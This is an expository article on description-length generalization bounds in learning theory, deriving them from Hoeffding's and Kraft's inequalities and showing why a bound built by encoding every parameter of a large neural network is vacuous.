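# Description-length bounds on the generalization gap, and why counting parameters says little about over-parameterized networks

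## Training error, test error and the gap between them

A description-length bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new cases. It proves that a model that can be described in few bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, does almost as well on new data as on the data it learned from. The obvious way to describe a neural network is to list its parameters, the numbers set by training. For a modern network, this list is so long that the resulting guarantee is usually empty. Yet networks with far more parameters than training examples often predict new data well, and researchers have looked for shorter descriptions that come closer to explaining why.

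### The terms, with one example

Suppose a neural network learns to sort photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries, from 50,000 labelled pictures. Each picture with its correct label is a training example, and m is the number of examples, here 50,000. A hypothesis is a fully specified predictor, which here means the network with every parameter set to a definite value. Changing one parameter gives a different hypothesis, even if the two agree on nearly every picture.

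The loss measures how badly a hypothesis does on one example. The simplest loss for the classifier is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training error is the average loss over the 50,000 training pictures. Expected error is the average loss over all the pictures the classifier might meet, weighted by how likely each is to turn up. Nobody can compute the expected error because these likelihoods are unknown, so people estimate it with the test error, which is the average loss on labelled pictures kept out of training.

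The generalization gap is the expected error minus the training error. A classifier that gets 2% of its training pictures wrong and would get 9% of new ones wrong has a gap of 7 percentage points. When the gap is large, the classifier is usually said to have overfit. A classifier with a small gap can still be bad. If the ten categories are equally common, a network that answers "cat" to every picture is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and new pictures, so its gap is about zero. A bound on the gap becomes useful when the training error is also low.

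Inferring test error from training error requires some link between the pictures in the training set and the pictures still to come. The standard assumption is that every example, old or new, is drawn independently at random from the same source. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a widely used textbook, introduces this assumption with a newcomer to an island who must learn which papayas taste good. The newcomer knows nothing about how papayas are distributed and can taste only a sample. Even if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, there is a small chance that every one in the sample is bad. No theorem can rule that out, so guarantees in this field hold except with some failure probability, written δ, over the draw of the sample.

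The assumption does not always hold. Fifty thousand frames from a few videos would not be independent draws, and a classifier trained on daylight photographs has no guarantee about its error on night photographs.

### One hypothesis, chosen in advance

The easiest case is a hypothesis fixed before the 50,000 pictures are collected, so that the pictures serve only to test it. Its losses on the pictures are then independent random values between 0 and 1, each with a mean equal to the expected error. The average loss should therefore be close to the expected error. The law of large numbers guarantees that the two converge as the number of pictures goes to infinity, but it doesn't bound the difference between them for 50,000 pictures.

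Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that does give one. In the one-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* sets out, applied to losses between 0 and 1, it reads:

P(expected error − measured error ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

Here ε is any positive margin. To turn this into a bound on the gap, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

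With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0068. So if the colleague's classifier gets 10% of the pictures wrong, its expected error is below 10.7%, and a claim of this kind fails at most 1% of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the two-sided version, which also limits how far the measured error can exceed the expected error. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and gives 0.0073 for the same m and δ.

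The formula includes no property of the classifier, so the margin is 0.68 percentage points for any classifier fixed in advance, whether it has four parameters or four billion.

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pictures, m, so with 500 pictures instead of 50,000 it is ten times as wide, about 6.8 points. The failure probability δ has a much weaker effect because it enters through a logarithm. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million widens the margin only from 0.68 to 1.18 points. This weak dependence later makes it possible to cover a great many hypotheses at once.

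### Why the guarantee fails after training

The training procedure selected this network because it did well on these particular 50,000 pictures, so its losses on them are no longer a fair sample of its losses in general. The step in the argument that treated those losses as independent draws around the expected error requires a hypothesis fixed in advance, so it fails here.

Coin flips show how large the gap can get. Suppose a predictor labels ten pictures as cat or dog by tossing a fair coin for each. Its expected error is 50%, and its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. Among 5,000 such predictors, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is over 99%. That predictor has zero training error, but its expected error on new pictures is still 50%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of the 5,000 predictors separately, but it doesn't apply to one selected for its low training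 error.

More data weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. On 50,000 cat-and-dog pictures, the best of a thousand coin-flip predictors has about a 70% chance of beating its expected error by more than 0.68 points, a margin that Hoeffding's inequality allowed a single predictor to exceed at most 1% of the time. The best of a million will typically have a training error near 48.9%, a gap of 1.1 points. This gap is still small, so choosing among a million predictors does little harm when there are 50,000 examples. But there are 2^50,000 ways to label 50,000 pictures "cat" or "dog", and a search through predictors that together produce every labeling will find one with no training errors, whatever the labels are.

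A predictor can always reach zero training error, without any luck, by memorizing the training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe one that returns the stored label for any input it has stored and answers 0 otherwise. In their example, half of all inputs have label 1 and exact repeats essentially never occur, so the predictor's expected error is one half.

One remedy is to use a test set. Ten thousand pictures that played no part in training are new data for the finished network, so Hoeffding's inequality does apply to them, with a margin of 1.5 points at δ = 0.01. This is generally the better tool for measuring how good a single network is. However, it uses up labelled data, and the margin no longer holds if people try many networks on the same test set and keep the best one, which is the coin-flip problem again. A test set also doesn't explain why the gap was small or show whether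 the next network's gap will be. A bound that uses only the training data has to account for the other networks that training could have produced.

### Capacity, and why statisticians counted parameters

A capacity measure is a number meant to express how prone a model, or a class of models, is to overfitting. Researchers use it to compare candidates before using data on them and to explain results afterwards. The simplest measure is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in the class, since the bounds depend on that number through its logarithm. A larger class is more likely to contain something close to the truth, but also more likely to contain something that fits the sample by accident, so choosing a class means balancing the risk of excluding good hypotheses against the risk of overfitting.

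Classical statistics mostly used the number of parameters for this purpose. Curve fitting shows why. A straight line has two coefficients and can pass through any two points at different horizontal positions, and a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten such points. When there are as many coefficients as points, the curve can fit any data perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has captured anything. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fit polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 to the same small data set. The training error falls as the degree rises, but the cubic is the sensible choice because the degree-2 curve is too stiff and the degree-10 curve overfits.

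Learning theory gave some support to the habit of counting parameters. The VC-dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that a class of binary classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of training examples that guarantees a small gap for every classifier in the class grows in proportion to the VC-dimension. For several textbook classes, the VC-dimension equals the parameter count: 1 for a threshold on a line, 2 for an interval, and 4 for an upright rectangle in the plane.

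A model's flexibility does not always match its number of parameters, and people knew this long before large neural networks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class with a single parameter, the frequency of a sine wave, whose VC-dimension is infinite because some frequency produces each possible labelling of any number of suitably placed points. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) gives a less contrived case. Psychologists have two competing formulas for how bright a light of a given intensity looks, Stevens's power law and Fechner's logarithmic law. Both have two free parameters, but Stevens's formula can fit many more patterns of data and so runs a larger risk of overfitting. Parameter count worked tolerably as a stand-in for flexibility where models were small and of similar form.

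A neural network is over-parameterized when it has more parameters than training examples, which usually means that it can fit the training set exactly. If the picture classifier has a million parameters, it has twenty for every training picture. By analogy with the polynomials, it should overfit badly, and a bound that grows with the number of parameters will allow for that. Such a bound may well be vacuous, meaning that it is true but no lower than the worst possible loss. For example, a bound of 140% on the classifier's error is correct but useless, because no error can exceed 100%. With ten equally common categories, a bound of 95% is hardly more useful, because random guessing already achieves an error of 90%.

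### Two things called minimum description length

Description length is another capacity measure, and the phrase "minimum description length", or MDL, has two uses that are easy to confuse.

The older use comes from the statistician Jorma Rissanen, whose *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978) started from the fact that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model assumed to have produced them. He proposed choosing the model that makes this number smallest, which settles both the number of parameters and their values. Grünwald, who traces the idea to Kolmogorov's work on the complexity of sequences and to Akaike's method of model selection, explains it through regularity. A string of 10,000 random coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. But if a string of that length has exactly four times as many 0s as 1s,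 one can describe it in about 7,200 bits by stating that fact and then giving the string's position in a list of all such strings. On this view, learning means finding regularities in the data, and a regularity is anything that shortens the description.

Roos emphasizes in *Minimum Description Length Principle* that the total description length must include the description of the model itself. In the best-known early formula, this adds (k/2) log n for k parameters and n observations, so for a given n it depends only on the number of parameters. Roos adds that modern versions of the principle go well beyond that formula.

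The other use, a guarantee about prediction, goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. The paper showed that any efficient algorithm for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis with zero training error is also a learning algorithm in the sense defined by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, meaning that with high probability its output has low error on new examples. The intuition is that few hypotheses are short, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them fits a large sample by luck.

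The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* allows the hypothesis's description to grow with the number of examples, m, as long as it grows more slowly than m, roughly like m raised to some power below 1. As the power approaches 1, the number of examples that the theorem requires grows without limit. A lookup table doesn't qualify, because it uses a fixed number of bits for every example it stores. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, recounts a partial converse that Board and Pitt proved in 1990. For many classes of concepts, whenever learning is possible at all, an algorithm that compresses in this way can do it. This result is about whole classes, so it does not imply that every individual network with a small gap has a short description in a given code.

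Rissanen's principle uses the sum of the bits for the model and the bits for the data given the model to choose a model. Grünwald stresses that none of the candidate models has to be true. The learning-theory bound counts only the bits for the hypothesis and combines them with the training error, measured separately, to give a numerical limit on the expected error under independent sampling. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also use the name "Minimum Description Length" for picking the hypothesis with the lowest value of this bound. Grünwald leaves classification problems of that sort almost entirely out of his book and remarks that the existing MDL methods for them can behave suboptimally.

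A description-length bound recovers part of the guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality gives, but for a hypothesis chosen after seeing the training data. It requires fixing the code before seeing the data, which also fixes the description length of every hypothesis that training might produce, but the final network doesn't have to be named in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe this as a weak form of committing to a hypothesis, with the commitment spread over many hypotheses.

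## How a prefix-free code bounds the generalization gap

For a single picture classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.68 percentage points at m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01. A description-length bound extends that guarantee to a list of hypotheses, even an infinite one, by giving each hypothesis its own margin, which is narrower when the hypothesis has a shorter description. The proof combines a fact about binary codes with a rule for dividing the failure probability δ among the hypotheses.

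### Prefix-free codes and Kraft's inequality

A code assigns each hypothesis a codeword, a finite string of 0s and 1s. The description length L of a hypothesis is the number of bits in its codeword. A code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another. For four picture classifiers A, B, C and D, one such code is A = 0, B = 10, C = 110 and D = 111. The string 110010 can be split into codewords in only one way, as 110, 0 and 10, so it decodes to C, A, B without separators.

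The code A = 0, B = 1, C = 00, D = 01 is shorter but not prefix-free, because the codewords for C and D both begin with the codeword for A. The string 00 could then decode as either C or A followed by A.

Being prefix-free limits how many short codewords a code can have. Once A has the codeword 0, every other codeword must start with 1, which rules out half of all longer strings. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^-L over all codewords in a prefix-free code is at most 1, where L is the length of each codeword. For the first code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. For the second, it is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5.

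Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the inequality with a thought experiment. They toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the sequence is a codeword. If the first L tosses match a particular codeword of length L, the process can't have stopped earlier, because then a shorter codeword would be the beginning of this one. So the process ends at this codeword with probability exactly 2^-L. It can end at only one codeword, so the probabilities for all the codewords add up to at most 1. They add up to less than 1 if the tosses can go on without ever producing a codeword.

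By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, since each contributes at least 2^-k to a sum that cannot exceed 1. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this scarcity in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They define a description length as any assignment of scores to predictors that satisfies Kraft's inequality, because their generalization bound uses no other property of a code.

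### Sharing out the failure probability

We fix a prefix-free code before seeing the data. We want a bound that holds for every hypothesis in the code at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calls δ a "confidence budget" to be divided among the hypotheses. A hypothesis with description length L gets δ·2^-L.

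Hoeffding's inequality applies to each hypothesis separately, with its own share in place of δ. So for any one hypothesis in the code, the probability is at most δ·2^-L that

gap ≥ sqrt( ln(1/(δ·2^-L)) / (2m) )

The logarithm splits into two terms, ln(1/(δ·2^-L)) = L ln 2 + ln(1/δ). The factor ln 2, about 0.693, appears because L is measured in bits while the inequality uses natural logarithms.

The last step is the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Here each event is the failure of one hypothesis's margin. The sum of the shares is δ times the Kraft sum, and the Kraft sum is at most 1, so the total is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the code satisfies

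gap ≤ sqrt( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

This is the description-length bound. Since it holds for all the hypotheses at once, it holds for whichever one the training procedure returns.

For the four classifiers, with m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the shares and margins are as follows.

| Classifier | Codeword | L | Share of δ | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.73 |
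| B | 10 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.77 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 0.00125 | 0.82 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 0.00125 | 0.82 |

Covering four classifiers instead of one loosens the bound very little, because halving a hypothesis's share adds one bit to L, which adds 0.693 to the numerator.

The union bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, which matters because all the classifiers are tested on the same pictures. But the bound can be loose. Two networks that agree on nearly every picture will nearly always fail together, yet the proof adds both failure probabilities in full. Seldin similarly argues that the variety of the candidate rules matters, rather than their number, because similar rules tend to be lucky on the same samples.

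The theorem has several names. Seldin calls it the Occam's razor bound, and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) uses the name "Countable Hypothesis Bound". Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give it in the form derived here. The best-known textbook version, Theorem 7.7 of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is slightly looser:

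gap ≤ sqrt( (L + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

The bounds differ because their proof starts from the two-sided Hoeffding inequality, which replaces 1/δ with 2/δ, and rounds L ln 2 up to L. The rounding has the greater effect, making the bound about 20% larger for long descriptions.

### Two ways to break the proof

If the code is not prefix-free, the shares can add up to more than δ. Suppose every binary string is a codeword. There are 2^k strings of length k, each with a share of δ·2^-k, so the shares for each length add up to δ. The shares for all strings of 1 to 1,000 bits add up to 1,000δ, which is 10 when δ = 0.01. An upper bound of 10 guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. If there is no limit on length, the sum is infinite.

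The other failure comes from choosing the code after seeing the data. Someone could train a network, then write a new code in which that network's codeword is the single bit 0, and claim a margin of 0.73 points. Kraft's inequality and the union bound still hold for the new code, but Seldin points out that Hoeffding's inequality requires a failure probability that does not depend on the sample. Here the network's share of the failure probability is large only because the network did well on these pictures.

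A code written after seeing the training data can give a bound far below the true gap. Among the coin-flip predictors that together produce all 2^50,000 cat-or-dog labellings, one has no training errors but an expected error of 50%, so its gap is 0.5. A code written afterwards could describe that predictor in one bit, which would give a bound of 0.0073. A code fixed in advance that gives all the predictors descriptions of equal length needs 50,000 bits for each, and the bound is 0.59. That bound is correct but useless, because guessing already gives an error of 50%.

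The rule still allows the training data to influence any choice that the description records. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) show that if someone prepares K configurations beforehand and picks one after seeing the data, recording the choice takes log2 K bits, rounded up. Trying 16 ways of rounding a network's weights and keeping the best therefore adds 4 bits.

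The decoder, which turns a codeword back into a hypothesis, can also be arbitrarily large, as long as it does not depend on the training sample. Lamb and colleagues start from language models that others have trained to judge whether text is safe, and adapt them with new examples. The original model is part of the decoder, so only the adaptation counts towards L.

### The bound in numbers

For the running example of 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.01, the bound grows with description length as shown here.

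| Description length | Bound on the gap | Theorem 7.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 | 1.00 |

A network described in 1,000 bits that gets 2% of its training pictures wrong has an expected error of at most 10.4%. With the same training error, this bound rises to 28% at 10,000 bits and to 85% at 100,000 bits, a little below the 90% error of random guessing.

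Unless the description is very short, ln(1/δ) hardly affects the bound, which depends mainly on the ratio of L to m. Guaranteeing a gap below 10 percentage points takes about 35 training examples per bit of description. The bound becomes vacuous at about 2.9 bits per example, or roughly 144,000 bits here.

That limit is close to the number of bits needed to memorize the training labels. One label out of ten equally likely categories takes log2 10 bits, about 3.3, so a list of all the training labels takes about 166,000 bits. A hypothesis description of that length could contain the whole list, and the bound it gives is 1.07. Seldin gives a small example in which a class contains every possible rule for predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and a learner sees the birthdays of n of them, drawn at random with possible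 repeats. Some rule fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions for the unseen students are only guesses, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Specifying one of the 2^(2n) rules takes 2n bits, and the bound is at least 0.83 for any n.

The bound can also be used to decide whether a more complicated hypothesis is worth having. Lengthening the description from 1,000 to 2,000 bits raises the bound on the gap from 0.084 to 0.118, so the longer description gives a better guarantee only if it lowers the training error by more than 3.4 percentage points.

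### A faster bound for zero training error

Over-parameterized networks often classify every training picture correctly, which allows a stronger bound. Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for classifiers with an expected error near 50%, where the training error fluctuates most, so its limit on the chance of reaching zero training error by luck is very loose. For a classifier fixed in advance with an expected error of 1%, the inequality limits the chance of getting all 50,000 pictures right to about 1 in 22,000, while the actual chance is 0.99^50,000, or about 1 in 10^218.

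The proof, which Yang and colleagues give in full, replaces Hoeffding's inequality with this direct calculation. If a fixed hypothesis has expected error p, its chance of making no mistakes on m independent examples is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). For a hypothesis of length L, set the threshold

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If p is above this threshold, the chance of a perfect score is at most e^(−εm), which equals δ·2^-L. This is the same share of δ as before, so the shares again add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every hypothesis in the code that has no training errors satisfies

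expected error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

This bound guarantees an error of at most 1.4% at 1,000 bits and 13.9% at 10,000 bits, compared with 8.4% and 26% for the square-root bound. Doubling the number of examples halves this bound, but the square-root bound needs four times as many examples to halve.

If the new bound is x, the square-root bound is sqrt(x/2), so the new bound is lower exactly when x is below 1/2. In the running example, this means descriptions of up to about 36,000 bits. For longer descriptions, the square-root bound is lower, but both are above 50%. Keeping (1 − p)^m instead of simplifying it gives a bound of 1 − e^(−x), which is lower than both at every length. At 100,000 bits, it is 75%, compared with 83% for the square-root bound.

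One mistake in 50,000 is enough to make the zero-error theorem inapplicable, but the guarantee doesn't jump back to the square-root bound. Seldin's textbook also covers the kl inequality, which adjusts to the training error. It measures the distance between a training error q and an expected error p by

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If we replace Hoeffding's inequality with the relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound and keep the same shares of δ, then kl(q‖p) is at most x = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m whenever p is above q. When q = 0, this again gives p ≤ 1 − e^(−x). For the 1,000-bit network with a training error of 2%, the new bound limits p to about 5.3%, roughly half of the 10.4% from the square-root bound.

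Yang and colleagues also bound the error of a learner that always picks the shortest hypothesis with no training errors. If some rule in the code labels every input correctly, the learner's choice can't be longer than that rule, so the rule's length limits the error. If the correct rule takes 1,000 bits, about 70,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 1% at δ = 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover the computation needed to find the shortest such hypothesis, which may be infeasible.

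### Codes and priors

The proof uses the code only through the weights 2^-L. Any other non-negative weights would do, provided that someone fixes them before seeing the data and that they add up to at most 1. Such a set of weights is called a prior. If P(h) is the weight of hypothesis h, its share of the failure probability is δ·P(h), and the bound becomes

gap ≤ sqrt( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

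Every prefix-free code gives a prior, by Kraft's inequality. Conversely, any prior P gives a prefix-free code in which hypothesis h has length L(h) = log2(1/P(h)) bits, rounded up. Rounding up can only reduce 2^(-L(h)), so the sum of these terms over all hypotheses stays at or below 1, as Kraft's inequality requires.

A prefix-free code with these lengths always exists. We can build one by taking the hypotheses from shortest length to longest and giving each hypothesis of length L a segment of width 2^-L on the line from 0 to 1, starting where the last one ended. Its codeword is the first L digits after the point when the segment's left end is written in binary. With lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the segments start at 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which gives the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 again. Because the segments don't overlap, no codeword is the beginning of another. Yang and colleagues note that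 the rounding adds at most one bit, so working with codes or with priors makes almost no difference.

The simplest prior gives each of M hypotheses weight 1/M, which corresponds to a code length of log2 M bits. The million coin-flip predictors therefore need about 20 bits each, and their bound is 1.36 points at m = 50,000. The best of them typically has a gap of 1.1 points, so the bound is fairly close in this case.

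Seldin uses a less uniform prior for decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. He counts 2^(2^d) trees of depth d, one for each way of labelling the 2^d possible sequences of answers. His prior uses d + 1 bits to state the depth and 2^d bits to pick out the tree. A tree of depth 10 takes 1,035 bits, and the bound on its gap is 0.085 for 50,000 examples. From depth 18 onwards the bound is vacuous. The class is infinite, but this does not loosen the bounds for shallow trees.

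In Bayesian statistics, a "prior" represents a degree of belief, but the weights here need not. Seldin describes them as an auxiliary construction for deriving the bound. If they are a poor guide to which hypotheses are good, the bound is loose but still true. According to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), a good bound requires that the hypotheses that fit the data also be likely under the prior, whatever the size of the class. The choice of weights, like the choice of language, is otherwise arbitrary, which affects how much the theorem can explain. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the same idea from a single hypothesis to a distribution over hypotheses.

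A common prior gives each hypothesis the weight 2^-K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed prefix-free programming language. No algorithm can compute K in general, but the length of any program that produces the hypothesis is an upper limit on K and therefore gives a valid bound. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that bounds with this prior can be informative even for models with many more parameters than data points, if the trained model compresses well.

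### Making an ordinary code prefix-free

Compressed files vary in length, and the set of possible files may not be prefix-free. One remedy, given in Shalev-Shwartz's *Introduction to Machine Learning* lecture slides, is to end each file with a symbol that appears nowhere else. Another is to state the file's length at the start, so that the decoder knows when to stop.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) calculate how many bits the conversion to a prefix-free code adds. They lengthen each description from L bits to L + 2 log2 L + 1. Each description then adds 2^-L/(2L²) to the Kraft sum, and there are at most 2^L descriptions of length L, so together they add at most 1/(2L²). Summing this bound over all L ≥ 1 gives π²/12, or about 0.82. Since this is below 1, a prefix-free code with the new lengths exists.

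The Elias gamma code provides a header of about this size. If the length L has k binary digits, the header is k − 1 zeros followed by those digits. The five-bit description 01101 has length 5, which is 101 in binary, so the header is 00101 and the full codeword is 0010101101. The decoder counts two 0s before the first 1, so it reads three digits starting from that 1, obtains 5, and then reads five more bits. For a description of 1,000 bits, the header takes 19 bits. Lamb and colleagues use a related header, the Elias delta code, which takes 16 bits.

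These extra bits are negligible for long descriptions. Adding the 21 bits from Finzi and colleagues' formula to a 1,000-bit description raises the bound in the running example from 0.0835 to 0.0844. For a million-bit description, the formula adds about 41 bits.

Codewords that all have the same length need no header if that length is fixed in advance. No string can be a prefix of a different string of the same length, and there are at most 2^L strings of L bits, so the Kraft sum is at most 1. Finzi and colleagues apply this to a network with N parameters stored at b bits each, which gives a prefix-free code with L = Nb. If someone chooses N or b after looking at the data, however, the description must also record that choice.

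### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves free

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the theorem requires independent examples from one source and limits the error only on new examples from that source. Yang and colleagues trained language models on worked solutions to nested calculations in which an intermediate value always equalled the final answer. The models solved 100% of new problems of the same kind. When the researchers removed this coincidence, accuracy fell to 7%, and in 93% of cases the model gave the intermediate value as its answer. A short rule such as "copy this value" can have a low description-length bound on its error for the training source and still be wrong on almost all examples from other sources.

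Each word in ordinary text also depends on the words before it, so bounds for language models must either treat whole documents as examples or use an inequality that doesn't require independence.

The loss must also be bounded. If its values span a range of width Δ instead of 1, the square-root bound on the gap is Δ times as large. The usual loss for language models grows without limit as the probability the model gave to the correct next word approaches zero, so researchers modify the model's predictions before applying the theorem.

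Finally, the hypotheses must be countable, meaning that one can list them one after another, possibly without end. There are only countably many finite binary strings, so no code can give a separate codeword to every network with real-valued weights. Computers store weights to finite precision, so the networks they run are countable. The bound applies to the exact hypothesis that the codeword describes. If someone rounds the weights to shorten the description, the bound covers the rounded network and must use that network's training error.

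The class of all Python programs is countable but has infinite VC-dimension, so no finite number of examples can guarantee a small gap for every program in it. Shalev-Shwartz asks in his slides how the theorem can still cover this class. It can because the number of examples required depends on the program. A 1,000-bit program needs about 140,000 examples for a guaranteed gap of 5 points at δ = 0.01, and longer programs need more, without limit.

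Within these assumptions, the theorem holds for any source of data and any way of finding the hypothesis. Gradient descent, exhaustive search and a lucky guess all get the same guarantee if they end at the same hypothesis. The training procedure does not have to aim for a short description, as long as someone can write one afterwards in the code fixed beforehand. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues consider this generality a limitation as well, because the bound ignores any favourable property of the algorithm that does not shorten the description. A hypothesis with a long description may still have a small gap, even though the theorem does not guarantee one.

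## Why writing down every parameter gives an empty bound

The most direct prefix-free code for neural networks is the fixed-length one that writes out all N parameters in b bits each, so that L = Nb. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, calls this the simplest code of its kind and notes that it makes the guarantee depend only on the number of parameters. With this parameter code, the description-length bound becomes

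gap ≤ sqrt( (Nb ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a "discretization trick" to reach a similar result by counting hypotheses. A class with N real-valued parameters is infinite, but a computer that stores each parameter in 64 bits can represent at most 2^(64N) of its members. For a classifier with one parameter, a threshold on a line, their formula requires about 14,000 examples to guarantee that the threshold with the lowest training error has a true error within 10 percentage points of the best threshold's, at δ = 0.01. They recommend the trick for rough estimates but point out that the result depends on the machine's number format. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers nearly halves the estimate, although the classifiers hardly change.

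### Where the bound passes 1

With 50,000 training images, the bound is vacuous for descriptions longer than about 144,000 bits. A description of that length can hold about 4,500 parameters at 32 bits each, or 9,000 at 16 bits.

Few image classifiers are that small. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. For each of ten categories, a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant. It therefore has 30,730 parameters, and at 32 bits each the bound on its generalization gap is 2.6.

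Neyshabur trained much larger networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Like the running example, it has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. One network was convolutional, meaning that each unit looks at a small patch of the picture and units at different positions share the same weights. It had 1.45 million parameters and classified roughly 90% of new pictures correctly. Its fully connected counterpart, in which every unit has a separate weight for every output of the previous layer, had 256 million parameters and classified roughly 64% correctly. Training used 16-bit arithmetic for nearly all operations, so 16 bits per parameter is a natural choice for the code.

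| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Description length | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-parameter classifier | 10 | 32 | 320 bits | 0.048 |
| Linear classifier | 30,730 | 32 | 983,000 bits | 2.6 |
| Convolutional network | 1.45 million | 16 | 23.2 million bits | 12.7 |
| Convolutional network | 1.45 million | 1 | 1.45 million bits | 3.2 |
| Fully connected network | 256 million | 16 | 4.1 billion bits | 168 |
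| Fully connected network | 256 million | 1 | 256 million bits | 42 |

The gap can't exceed 1, so bounds of 12.7 and 168 rule nothing out. Writing down the fully connected network's parameters takes more than three times as many bits as storing its training set, 50,000 uncompressed pictures that take up 1.23 billion bits at 8 bits per colour value.

Lowering the precision helps only a little, because the bound is proportional to the square root of b, the number of bits per parameter. Going from 16 bits to 1 divides the bound by four. The parameter code uses at least one bit per parameter, but a bound below 1 would require less than one bit for every ten parameters in the convolutional network, and less than one for every 1,800 or so in the fully connected network.

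The faster bound for networks without training errors doesn't help either. For the convolutional network at one bit per parameter, even its tightest form, 1 − e^(−x), only guarantees an expected error of at most 99.9999998%.

Enough data would make the bound informative. At 16 bits per parameter, the square-root bound would fall to 1 with about 8 million pictures for the convolutional network and 1.4 billion for the fully connected one. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points would take a hundred times as many. The same code can therefore give an informative bound for language models that train on enough text.

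### One length for every weight setting

Giving every codeword the same length means choosing a uniform prior. At 16 bits per parameter, the convolutional network has 2^23,200,000 possible weight settings, a number with almost seven million digits, so each setting has a prior probability of 2^-23,200,000.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that a uniform prior gives every hypothesis the same guarantee. The theorem then reduces to uniform convergence, which requires one margin to hold for all hypotheses in the class at once. That margin has to be wide enough for the worst weight setting, no matter which setting training finds.

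The code length also depends on how the network is written down. Neyshabur's fully connected network can compute any function that the convolutional network can, if we copy the convolutional weights to the corresponding connections at each position and set all other weights to zero. The two networks then give the same answer for every picture, so they have the same gap, but the bound is 12.7 for the convolutional network and 168 for the fully connected one.

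The code can remove this discrepancy by using its first bit to indicate whether the rest of the codeword lists the weights of a convolutional network or a fully connected one. A convolutional network then takes 23.2 million bits plus one, even when the code also covers the larger class. The codewords for all other settings of the fully connected network become one bit longer, which does no harm because their bound was already vacuous. Adding one bit to every codeword of the parameter code always frees half of the total weight that Kraft's inequality allows, which can be used for shorter descriptions of selected networks.

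Uniform priors also waste probability on duplicate weight settings. For example, swapping two hidden units in a fully connected layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) found that accounting for a finite set of such symmetries can lower the term that plays the role of description length in a PAC-Bayes bound by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries. Likewise, if S weight settings compute the same function, a code needs to include only one of them, which saves at most log2 S bits.

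Fixing the order of the hidden units saves few bits compared with the length of the parameter code. One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks has a single hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 parameters. The units can appear in 600! orders, so fixing one order saves about 4,700 bits, while writing down every parameter at 16 bits each takes 7.5 million bits.

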